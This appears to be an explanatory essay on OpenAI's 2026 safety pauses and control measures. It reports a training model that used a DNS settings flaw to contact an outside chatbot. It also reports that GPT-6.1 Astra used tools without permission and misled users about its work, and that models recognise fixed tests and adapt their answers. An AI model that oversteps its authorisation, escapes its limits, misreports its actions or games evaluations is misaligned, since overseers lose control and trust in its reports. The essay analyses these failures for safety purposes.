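OpenAI's second pause in three months shows how a repair can leave another route open. OpenAI paused some training and began strengthening its safeguards after the attack on Hugging Face in July. On 20 September, a research model in training used a flaw in the settings for DNS, which translates web addresses into numerical ones, to contact an outside chatbot. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that a monitoring model detected this. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

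The company also built a central control system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the control system fails, it blocks the models' requests until it is working again. This kind of repair is useful even when developers don't know why a model misbehaved, but it only limits the harm from a bad objective and doesn't improve the objective.

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but announced in late September that it would not, because of problems found in internal tests. The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws* quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying that the model fell short in staying within its authorisation and in how it told users about its work. According to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), OpenAI had designed the model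 to work more independently and to persist when it met obstacles. In tests, it sometimes tried to use tools or services without permission and was more likely to mislead users about what it had done.

This looks like the trade-off in the coding example. Persistence helps a model complete tasks, which developers can count, but it can also lead the model to exceed limits that a completion score doesn't measure. OpenAI evidently measured separately whether the model stayed within those limits, and gave the results enough weight to cancel a launch. It had not given that much weight to testers' doubts about GPT-4o. Supporters of iteration can fairly count this as a success, since OpenAI saw the failure before any customer used the model.

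Origo reports that OpenAI may train the underlying model further and use it for later releases. The developers may correct the cause of the overreach if they work out why persistence led to it. But if they only train the model until it passes the same tests, a pass will be weaker evidence than the original failure was.

Results can also differ between tests. According to OpenAI documentation cited by Origo, the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which the company did release, respected more safety restrictions overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Origo also reports that Astra sometimes acted outside its assigned task in simulated cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Both findings can be true, because a model can respect more restrictions overall and still overstep in some situations.

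In a post summarised by РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, OpenAI has since acknowledged that fixed tests cover only known risks and that models can recognise such tests and adapt their answers. It wants to combine them with monitoring of real use and with AI agents that search for new failures. It has also given four outside organisations access to its internal systems. One of them, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This could reveal failures that the company's repairs have hidden from its own tests, provided that OpenAI doesn't start optimising for Transluce's tests as well.

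Holding back a release can't prevent harm that happens earlier. Gradual release was supposed to let developers learn from small failures in use, but in the attack on Hugging Face, the DNS incident and Anthropic's four cases, systems did harm or escaped their limits during training or evaluation. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI therefore argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

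### Slowing down before a failure

Both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents. If the most dangerous failures give no early warning, developers would have to slow down without a warning. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Smaller research runs continued. He said that no incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted stronger safeguards and better alignment first, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Such a delay gives people more time between reviews, as the theorem on updating requires, but it helps only if they use the time to find problems they could not see before.

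Hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers could raise these limits as safety methods improve. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing a limit. For the first limit, the proposal focuses on whether people can still monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as abilities grow. This addresses the critics' main worry, since developers can't correct failures they can no longer see.

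The limits require a measure of ability. OpenAI favours using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company close to a limit based mainly on perplexity would therefore have a reason to focus on those techniques, and its models could become much more capable while their perplexity barely changed.
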